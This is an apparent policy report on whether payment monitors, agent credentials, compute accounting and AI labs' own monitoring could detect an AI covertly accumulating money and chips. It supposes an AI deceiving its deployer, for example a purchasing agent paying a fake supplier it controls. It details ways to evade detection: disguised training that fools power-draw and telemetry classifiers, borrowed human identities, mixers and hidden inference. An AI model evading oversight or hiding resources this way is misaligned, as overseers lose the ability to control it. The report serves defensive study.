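The unfamiliar schemes were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. The project designed them from expert advice and published work on human criminals. One involved new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour, dealings with risky countries and money that moved on quickly, all warning signs that also appeared among the seven familiar types. Another relied on cash deposits, which an AI would find hard to make. An AI paying for servers out of freelance income might show none of these signs.

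The data also contained no business accounts, so it could not have included the manufacturer or its fake supplier. The simulated criminals didn't change their methods when models began to catch them. The BIS Innovation Hub expects the results to apply to real consumer payments, but calls the overall improvement "material, but small".

Its earlier Project Aurora reported much larger gains: detection was three times as accurate, with 80% fewer false positives. But Aurora compared pooled analysis with separate banks using fixed rules, while Hertha compared it with banks that already had their own modern model. A bank may be able to get much of the gain from replacing old rules without pooling data. Vendors can also make their products look better by comparing them with weak systems.

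### Clearing the queue

Someone has to investigate the alerts, and most of them are false. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that up to 95% of alerts at some banks are false. If one alert in 20 led to a report, the 4.8 million reports that US institutions filed in 2025 would have required 96 million alerts. Investigating them at half an hour each would have taken about 24,000 people working full time for a year. The work is also quite concentrated, with the ten biggest filers submitting about 45% of all reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

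An investigator spends much of the half-hour gathering information, a task well suited to an AI agent. The agent can collect the account's history, look up a company and its owners, compare the case with earlier ones and draft a report. In 2026, FIS, a banking software supplier, and the AI company Anthropic announced an agent for investigating alerts.

An agent like this can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are genuine, and enough staff to investigate 200. If the staff choose alerts at random, they will find about ten of the genuine cases. Suppose instead that an AI agent reads all 1,000 and closes 900, including five of the genuine cases by mistake. The staff can then investigate all the remaining 100 and find 45 genuine cases, more than four times as many as they would by choosing at random.

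The five alerts that the monitoring agent closes could always be of the same kind. If it reliably closes alerts about small suppliers with tidy paperwork, a purchasing agent that keeps tidy paperwork runs no risk of being caught, whereas every criminal runs some risk when staff choose alerts at random. The bank could guard against this by having a person review a random sample of the closed alerts.

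Vendors can easily measure and advertise the minutes an agent saves per alert, but an agent can save a lot of time by closing every alert. A bank would learn more by testing the agent on old cases with known outcomes, mixed with some planted ones, and counting how many genuine cases it wrongly closed. Surveys are even weaker evidence. Mastercard's *The right side of AI* surveyed 300 fraud executives, who can say what they use and what they think of it but can't report fraud they never found.

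Some vendors' claims hold up when checked. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write that prevented losses are outpacing criminal gains. In 2025, the value of fraud that UK banks prevented rose 11%, while total losses rose 4%. But the prevented figure covers only unauthorised fraud, and losses from authorised fraud rose 19%.

Faster investigation could also shift the backlog from banks to the authorities. If an AI agent can draft a report in a minute, banks can file defensive reports with almost no effort, while the fines for missing one stay large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. Banks might then send the authorities ten million reports a year, and the evidence from Jensen and colleagues suggests this wouldn't reliably produce more convictions. The authorities could use AI to read the reports,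 but they would also need banks to stop reporting activity that nobody believes is suspicious.

Even a very good AI investigator would probably close an alert about an AI that earned its money honestly, because the contracts, invoices and tax payments would all be in order. It would decide differently only if it knew that the freelancer named on the account wasn't doing the work.

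## Whether AI agents can be made to identify themselves

A credential for an AI agent is a digital record of whom the agent acts for, which an outsider can check. If agents had to carry credentials, an investigator could find out that software was doing a freelancer's work. If nearly all honest agents carried one, monitors could check those agents lightly and examine only the rest closely.

Suppose agents make 10 million payments a day, and 100 of them come from an AI engaged in covert accumulation. The monitor catches 90% of illicit payments and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If it searches every payment, it raises about 10,000 false alerts and 90 true ones, so fewer than 1% are genuine. Now suppose that 99% of the payments carry a valid signature and that the covert AI can't get one. The monitor searches the remaining 100,000 payments and raises about 100 false alerts and the same 90 true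 ones. Almost half the alerts from the same monitor are now genuine.

If agents' payments grew from 10 million to 100 million a day and the signed share stayed at 99%, unsigned payments would grow from 100,000 to 1 million a day. The signed share would have to rise to 99.9% to keep unsigned payments at 100,000 a day, and above 99.9% to reduce them.

The example also leaves out people, who don't carry agent credentials. An unsigned AI could hide among them. Agents now make only about 0.4% of online purchases, so signing 99% of those would remove only about 0.4% of the purchases monitors have to search. If agents made 90% of purchases, signing 99% of theirs would leave about 11% of all purchases to search, nearly all of them made by people. The number of human shoppers can't grow as fast as the number of agents, so credentials could eventually keep the search close to its present size while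 the economy grew.

### Honest agents that look like bots

Monitors need credentials from agents partly because older ways of recognising a customer work badly on them. Fraud systems learned from people, who pause, mistype and move a mouse across the page. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded such behaviour on a website they built, where seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse towards it.

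This looks like an attack to a system trained on human behavior. In *Fraud in the age of agentic* (Ionescu, 2025), Jeff Otto of Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, warns that legitimate agents often resemble malicious bots and that merchants will turn away more genuine customers as a result. Walmart's checks for human visitors have interrupted Meta's shopping agent, Muse, even though Walmart is a Muse partner, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

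Dishonest agents benefit from the same confusion. Feedzai, another fraud-prevention firm, points out in Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* that stolen passwords work and that a successful login doesn't show who or what is using the account.

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the US. The figures are Visa's own, and it sells a product to address the problem. Visa doesn't give a starting count or a growth rate for legitimate bots, so the figures don't show whether malicious bot activity is growing faster than legitimate bot activity.

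Merchants already make many mistakes with human customers. In a survey that Visa commissioned, 65% of merchants said they wrongly challenge or decline between 2% and 10% of legitimate customers, and fraud averaged 3.5% of orders. At that rate, a merchant with 1,000 orders would have about 35 fraudulent ones. If it wrongly challenged 5% of the others, it would inconvenience about 48 honest customers. The survey covers all customers, so it doesn't show how much worse merchants do with agents.

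### From permission to receipt

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies each step from a user's permission to a record of the purchase. Google developed it and gave it to an industry body that creates open standards, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved it and that nobody has changed it since.

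Suppose a manager at the manufacturer wants an agent to buy bolts without asking again. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Flow Examples* describe the steps:

1. The agent drafts the limits of its permission, such as no more than $400, on one card, by Friday.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the manager these limits. The manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs two "open mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both include the agent's public key, so only the holder of the agent's secret key can use them.
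3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller returns a signed statement of what is in it and what it costs.
4. The agent writes two "closed mandates" for that exact cart and signs them with its own key. They include a hash of the seller's statement, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
5. The company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the manager's limits and issues a token for this payment.
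6. The seller checks the purchase mandates against the cart and the limits, then sends the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this cart.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, an investigator can combine these with the mandates to see what the manager allowed and what the agent bought.

The AP2 specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the checks must run in ordinary code even where a language model handles the conversation. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign in place of the user, but the signature then proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. AP2 doesn't set rules for how long anyone must keep the records.

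AP2 would stop the manufacturer's purchasing agent from paying its fake supplier only if the manager set the right limits. The wallet company could refuse the payment if the mandate named approved suppliers and the agent couldn't edit the list. If the mandate limited only the price, the payment would go through with genuine signatures, and the seller's check wouldn't help because the agent controls the seller. An auditor who later became suspicious would still have an unusually complete record.

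Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts earlier, when an agent first contacts a merchant's website. The agent signs its request. The merchant reconstructs the text the agent should have signed and checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat reports that the merchant also looks for the agent in Visa's registry of approved agents. In Mastercard's similar scheme, the networks that deliver a merchant's web pages can make the check and block untrusted traffic.

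### What is in use

The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* reports that agents have used Visa's scheme to make real purchases at lastminute.com and other merchants, with more than 30 European card issuers taking part. The scheme links each payment to a verified user and a specific instruction. Visa (2026) reports that by November 2026 more than 175 issuers in 45 markets had joined its wider programme, and over 140 merchants, payment companies and other firms had signed up to test accepting agents' payments.

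Shop Pay, the e-commerce company Shopify's checkout service, uses Mastercard's Agent Pay, The Paypers reports. Mastercard's newer Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, is closer to the manufacturer's situation. A business issues credentials to its own agents and sets limits that apply at the moment of payment, and the seller can see which business the agent represents. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore. AP2 is less settled because working groups at the FIDO Alliance are still standardising it, according to AP2.

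Counts of participating banks don't show what share of agents' payments carry a signature. Until recently, very few agents seem to have been able to sign. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The index predates Visa's European launch, so the figures have probably improved.

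### An ID for every agent

Payment credentials cover purchases, but an AI could also open accounts, send messages or rent servers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that would show which agent was involved in an interaction, with an attached "agent card" of further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by proposing an ID for each "instance" of an AI, roughly one user's running session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. The ID could link to past incidents, the instance that created this one, and any instances this one created.

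These links could help against an AI that copies itself. If one of the purchasing agent's copies sent spam and somebody reported it, investigators could trace that copy to the original and then to the other copies. But Chan and colleagues expect the company running the model to issue the IDs, and copies running themselves on rented chips would have no such company. Even on a company's own servers, a user could break the link by pasting an old session's contents into a new one.

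One proposal is for services that handle money to limit how fast an AI without an ID can act, while still giving it access. This would cap how much an unidentified AI could take through each account. It would be less effective against an AI that acted slowly through many accounts.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or company much as a number plate ties a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name until an investigator had grounds to ask for it. The paper also proposes separate "agent channels" into online services, which a service could close in an emergency without shutting out its human customers. Monitoring a channel would miss much of the activity if few agents used it.

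They also propose that auditors certify agents' properties, such as which tools they can use, but they cite TRUSTe as a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites, and one study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. Sites with something to hide may have had more reason to want a certificate, and the same could be true of an AI that was covertly accumulating money.

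### A valid credential in the wrong hands

A credential shows who is responsible for an agent but not what the agent intends. The purchasing agent would have a valid one, because the manufacturer did deploy it. A credential also doesn't prove that an AI is present, since an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that a copy of an agent's access key is cryptographically identical to the original.

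Light checks on signed agents would therefore help a covert AI that obtained a credential. In the example with 10 million payments, its payments would move from the 100,000 that the monitor searches closely to the 9.9 million that it barely examines. Random audits of signed payments would reduce this advantage. The mandates would make each audit easier, because the auditor could compare what the agent bought with what its owner had allowed. The owner or issuer could also cancel a credential if someone found a problem.

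An agent can avoid identifying itself by using a person's identity. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, when Muse browses the web it "will appear as your activity". ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports that NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders want clearer disclosure whenever an AI takes part in a transaction. Disclosure rules would work on companies like Meta, which regulators can fine, but not on a person who helps an AI by opening an account with a real passport and letting the AI use it.

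### Paying without a name

An AI that uses cryptocurrency may not need anybody's identity. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that an address for receiving money requires only a secret key and a matching public key. Software can generate any number of these pairs, and no bank can halt the payments. Issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can block an address, however, so Marino and Juels's claim that nobody can freeze an account on a blockchain is too strong for those coins.

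Authorities have more control where cryptocurrency enters the ordinary economy. Exchanges that convert it into dollars often have to identify their customers. But Marino and Juels list several ways to avoid these identity checks, including exchanges with lax checks and "mixers", which obscure where coins came from. If a cloud provider accepted cryptocurrency, its own identity checks would be the only obstacle to an AI buying its services.

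Cryptocurrency payments can carry credentials too, and AP2 includes sample code for attaching mandates to payments over x402. Honest agents could use this to distinguish themselves from anonymous ones, but an anonymous agent could still buy from any seller that didn't ask for a mandate.

### Who turns unsigned agents away

Credentials will spread only if agents are worse off without them, but at some shops agents may be worse off identifying themselves. Amazon publishes a file that lists which pages automated visitors may read, and Search Engine Journal found that it bars 99 named agents from the whole site. Amazon couldn't list Muse in the file because Muse has no published name, but it blocked Muse anyway in September 2026 and complained that it doesn't identify itself. A developer might reasonably conclude that a clear name makes an agent easier to exclude.

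Merchants decide whether to allow agents largely for commercial reasons. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Amazon's chief executive has said the company might work with outside agents on suitable terms, and that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. Merchants have no particular reason to turn away an unsigned agent that pays on time.

Banks have more reason to refuse, because they often bear the cost of fraud. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with card numbers its customers have given them, but that agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. So an agent blocked by one bank could try a card from another.

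A standard can become almost universal without a law requiring it. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and shows that a site controls the address it claims. HTTPS became normal partly because browsers warned people about sites without it. Card networks could put similar pressure on agents by charging more for unsigned purchases. This would be harder, because a browser can easily tell whether a site uses HTTPS, but a card network would have to recognise an unsigned agent posing as a person.

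One way to do that is to analyse behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and it detected all seven agents. The bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large web security company, caught only one. The classifier detected even Browser Use, which is marketed as browsing "like a human", so disguise isn't yet very good. However, the classifier was trained on examples of the same seven agents, and its human examples all came from students at one university. It might do much worse with an agent that wasn't in its training data, particularly one trained to move a mouse the way people do.

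## Compute: whether chips and their workloads can be accounted for

An AI that can pay anonymously still needs chips to run on, and chips are harder to hide than payments, which can cross a border in a second. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool each AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make advanced chips in 2023. Buyers put most of the chips in large buildings with high-capacity, metered power connections.

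Data centres' electricity use is growing slowly compared with digital commerce. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 1,000 by 2030, growth of about 16% a year. By comparison, x402 payments on one network multiplied many thousandfold in little more than a year. Anyone monitoring data centres through their power use would have about twice as much electricity to account for in 2030 as in 2025.

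Electricity use understates the growth of computing because each generation of chips does more work per unit of energy. A hidden AI of a given size therefore needs less power every year. The $30 million that an AI could hide among 100 million bank accounts would rent about 1,700 chips for a year. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would use only 15 gigawatt-hours, or 0.003% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide. A load of 1.7 megawatts would look very odd in a building that was supposed to be a warehouse, but in a data centre that rents out chips it would look like an ordinary customer's, so a monitor there has to find out what the chips are doing.

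### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting means keeping and checking a record of where AI chips are and what they are used for. Researchers developed it for governments that might want to limit the training of very large models. The first detailed proposal was Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how the run had produced that snapshot. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could gather many untracked chips.

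Two later reports, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how rival countries could check each other this way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Register the chips. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, or follow new chips from the factory.
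2. Log the hours. The data centre records when each chip was working and on which job.
3. Declare the workloads. The owner states what each job was, preferably in a form that keeps the model and data confidential.
4. Re-run a sample. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust, and compare the results.
5. Subtract. If the declared jobs are genuine, only the remaining hours could have gone to something forbidden, and the owner has to show that they are too few.

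Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the owner declares jobs that used 6.9 million of them. If 1% of the declared hours were false, re-running about 300 randomly chosen hours would probably expose at least one false one.

That leaves 300,000 unexplained chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a recent chip, that is enough time for about 4 × 10²³ operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At this rate, the data centre would take about 19 years to accumulate enough unexplained hours for one such run, so its owner could make a convincing case that they weren't used for one. But a hundred data centres with the same gap could together reach the threshold in about ten weeks. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread training over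 many sites this way, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

The subtraction also works only if inspectors know about every data centre. Baker and colleagues treat finding them all as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. They propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could start soon because they need little new technology. The first three can probably be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems.

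### Detecting training from the power supply

Re-running jobs requires a lot of cooperation from the owner. Inspectors need much less to measure power use on the incoming cable, and they can own the meter. Inferring what kind of job a chip or data centre is running from external measurements like these is called workload classification.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for regular dips in a data centre's power draw. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results, about once a second, and they draw less power during the exchange. Inference doesn't produce such regular dips, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

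The difficulty is that the beat drifts as chips overheat or one slow machine holds up the rest. The detector therefore follows it, using a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later adapted to search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each possible rhythm stands out in each piece. It then finds the path through the pieces with the highest score:

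- score = (total strength of the rhythm along the path − a penalty for each change of rhythm) ÷ number of pieces

If the score is above a threshold that only 1% of inference recordings reach, the detector reports training.

When the owner made no attempt to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of runs, even when the rhythm of their power use drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but 23% when it drifted moderately. The detector needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A typical billing meter records a total every 15 minutes or so, which is far too infrequent for this method.

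A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a data centre that did nothing but inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive recordings, which reduces false alarms to about one wrongly flagged data centre per thousand compliant ones.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the training, at various strengths, and only one was very effective against the detector. In its most effective form, it concealed training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87% of runs within a day. Most of the rest would probably have escaped detection however long the meter ran. This form also made training less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93% more compute. Another form of the same method took 267% more, and the test caught every run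 that used it within six hours.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. They measured the overhead of hiding training on a very small language model. The detector also responds to the rhythm, whatever causes it. When they tested five other loads with a similar rhythm, including a regular stream of inference requests, the detector flagged at least 97% of the recordings as training. An inspector would therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to visit and ask questions.

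### How much work a meter can miss

A meter might also limit the total amount of computing, whatever its purpose, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that this limit is weak. The energy per operation depends on details that an outside meter can't record. On Nvidia's A100 chip, declared work in a single number format took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An inspector has to accept any total in that range, and the uncertainty leaves room for other work:

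- hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Here, work is a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format. If declared work takes up 42% of it, the limit on hidden work is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work that exceeds this capacity, which is possible because some other formats run faster. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run might have.

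The first term in the formula grows in proportion to the amount of declared work, so more legitimate computing provides more cover for undeclared work, just as more legitimate payments do when a payment monitor's baseline is uncertain. But a chip, unlike a bank account, has limited capacity, and one that spends every second on declared work has no time for anything else.

If inspectors re-run the declared work and measure its energy use, the worst case falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 with every restriction that Kimpson and colleagues consider, including an assumption about what the hidden work is. But re-running helps only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the original job ran, and no outsider can verify that yet. Without it, the worst case stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and don't claim that the result carries over to a whole building. If it did,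 a 10,000-chip data centre could hide the work of 590 chips even at 0.059.

Readings from the chips are more informative. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters that come with Nvidia chips, such as temperature, power and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it almost always recognised training spread over several chips. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised runs, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used tricks it hadn't seen. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a million chips doing other work would produce about 30,000 false alerts at any one time.

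An owner who controls the chips could falsify the counters, so Rahman and Tajdari say inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware, which doesn't exist yet. The problem is smaller for an AI that rents its chips. They say a cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the machine and could take the readings itself.

Both kinds of classifier need some idea of what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach of recording the permitted work first and then flagging anything that differs from it. A sensor clamped to the power cable of one chip caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. (One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if 10,000 chips all behaved like this one, they would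 produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.)

The monitor's accuracy depends on the initial recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm was on for nearly all of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would soon have noticed the mistake. When the recording included unauthorised work, the monitor missed hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### An AI that only runs

All these methods are designed to detect hidden training, but an AI could accumulate money without training anything. It could run copies of a finished model, sell their work and save the income. These studies treat running a finished model, known as inference, as permitted. In the simulated data centre, the innocent case is a building full of inference workloads, so even a perfect detector would classify the AI's copies as innocent.

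The subtraction step doesn't help much either. The 300,000 unexplained chip-hours were far too few for a large training run, but they would keep 417 chips running nonstop for the month. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to leave smaller users alone, so the proposals wouldn't cover an AI with 417 chips.

One idea Scher and Thiergart favour is to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, so that the groups can't train a large model together but can still answer text requests. An AI that supported itself through freelance writing or programming could work well within that limit.

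An AI trying to improve itself would probably have to train, which might expose it. Before then, monitors would have to examine the content of its inference to catch it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers over every user's prompts and the model's answers and tool use. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the paper concludes that this would give high confidence only if monitors observed virtually all the relevant clusters. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion and suggest keeping a model's weights (its trained parameters) inside one closely watched data centre. That could work for a secret model, but not for one that anyone can already download.

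The best reply is still that only a few companies run the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues argue that this matters more as models do more of their reasoning when used, because a runaway AI needs access to inference more than it needs to steal weights or train a new model. They estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens (word fragments) a day, costing about $75. The manufacturer's purchasing agent, which takes $300 a week, could afford four days of this a week.

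A bill of $75 a day wouldn't attract attention by itself. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that put inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023, so the ordinary use surrounding such a bill is growing quickly. Their interviewees thought traffic to the providers would stand out only if its scale or timing was unusual. The providers can learn more from the text of prompts and answers, but some let business customers opt out of having it logged.

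There is some evidence that text can reveal bad behaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 AI conversations that users had posted publicly over six months and found 698 credible incidents of scheming. Most involved AIs deceiving or disobeying the people they worked for. None involved a hidden AI running independently on rented servers, which would have no user to post its conversations.

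An AI that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would also avoid the providers. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it would leave almost no external traces, and they warn that the opportunity to detect such AIs may be closing as more agents run locally. The AI would usually have to accept a weaker model, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, but that gap matters little if its freelance work is already good enough to sell.

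### What cloud providers could check

An AI that owns no hardware can rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. In that case no AI developer is involved, and the cloud provider is the only company that can observe the operation.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total computing twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to approved auditors. The provider would calculate it from records that it mostly has already:

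- operations = the chip's peak operations per second × the share of that peak in use × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer with ten chips would perform about 6 × 10²² operations in six months, less than a thousandth of the old US reporting threshold. The report would correctly list the manufacturer's agent and its copies, but among many other small customers. If the agent and its copies spread across ten providers, each report would show one chip. The proposal therefore calls for providers to share information, which would help only if they could tell that the ten accounts belonged to the same customer.

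Reporting twice a year is also slow. If the hidden AI doubled its use of chips every month, it would be using 64 times as many by the second report as at the first. Providers bill much more often, so they could run the same calculation daily at little cost and look for growth. A successful start-up's use would grow too, so the provider would have to ask who was behind the growth.

Identity checks would make that question easier to answer, but Bollinger and colleagues report that an agent can currently buy inference from commercial providers under a pseudonym. Stricter identity rules would stop an AI that had only a crypto wallet, but not one with a human ally like those Karnofsky describes.

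### What exists and what is only proposed

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone could use them. Experiments since then have mostly been about classifying workloads.

| Measure | Status | What it would reveal about an AI that only runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | in use | a customer who pays |
| Export licences and end-user paperwork | in force in the US | nothing, if it rents its chips |
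| Chip register | proposed, feasible soon | who owns the chips it uses |
| Location checks built into chips | proposed | roughly where those chips are |
| Usage meters built into chips | no working prototype | how much computing took place |
| Regular reports on each cloud customer | proposed | its total, among other small totals |
| Trusted centres for re-running jobs | still to be built | a false declaration, if the sample includes it |
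| Power metering to find training | tested in simulation | nothing, unless it trains |
| Comparison with recorded permitted work | tested on one chip | perhaps something, but untested on hidden inference |

The measures already in use reveal the least about what a chip is doing. Of those not yet in use, the closest to being ready is probably a register that would give each advanced chip an identity number and track it from manufacture to disposal, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the register as feasible in the near term.

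### Chip smuggling as a trial of the register

US export controls already require sellers to know where restricted chips are going and who will use them, which is roughly what the first entry in a chip register would record. Smugglers have been trying to evade these controls.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but the indictment says that an accomplice soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian official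 to say all 27 had gone on to China.

At that order's price per server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 8,500 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly a year. So if the charges are accurate, one small company got enough hardware past paperwork checks to carry out the kind of project that compute accounting is supposed to prevent.

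The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The October 2026 arrest doesn't show when investigators first became suspicious, since they may have spent a long time gathering evidence. But NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* adds that the conspiracy continued until at least mid-August, according to the charging papers. Whenever the authorities noticed, the buyers would have used the chips for many months. The payments also left a trail. Prosecutors say Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024 alone.

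A larger case casts doubt on physical inspection. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting at least $2.5 billion of equipment to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The company's co-founder, one of the three, has pleaded not guilty. Counting boxes is the cheapest part of compute accounting, and governments could begin immediately, but inspectors also have to check that the boxes contain working chips.

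The two cases together involve about $2.8 billion in alleged smuggling. If the charges hold, that is a minimum for the trade, because it excludes smuggling that investigators haven't found. In a separate case, Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of the newer B300 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes US prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate. It also reports that the US Commerce Department will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some buyers.

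The current system relies heavily on what the buyer says at the time of sale. A proper register would improve on it by letting an inspector check in 2025 where a chip sold in 2023 is. The chips could also help to verify their own location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip replies to coded messages from servers in known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the scheme needs better security than present chips seem to have. It would also miss older chips already in use, which the paper points out can be combined with newer ones.

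Smugglers have to move hardware across borders, which takes freight companies, customs papers and accomplices, and investigators eventually found some of them. An AI accumulating computing power can instead rent chips where they are. A complete register would then list each chip's location and owner correctly even while the AI was running on it. Smuggled chips may also be a problem, because their owners have their own reasons to keep inspectors out and may not ask a paying customer many questions.

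## Whether alarms lead to action in time

A cloud provider that notices something odd about a customer has to find out who the customer is before it can act, and it risks losing an honest client. An AI company that monitors its own agents has an easier job because it owns the machines, can read what the agents write, and can switch them off at any time. If alarms don't lead to quick action in that setting, they probably won't at a bank or a cloud provider.

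### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents that its own staff used. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. It read everything an agent saw and did in a session, including the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and, over tens of millions of sessions, raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

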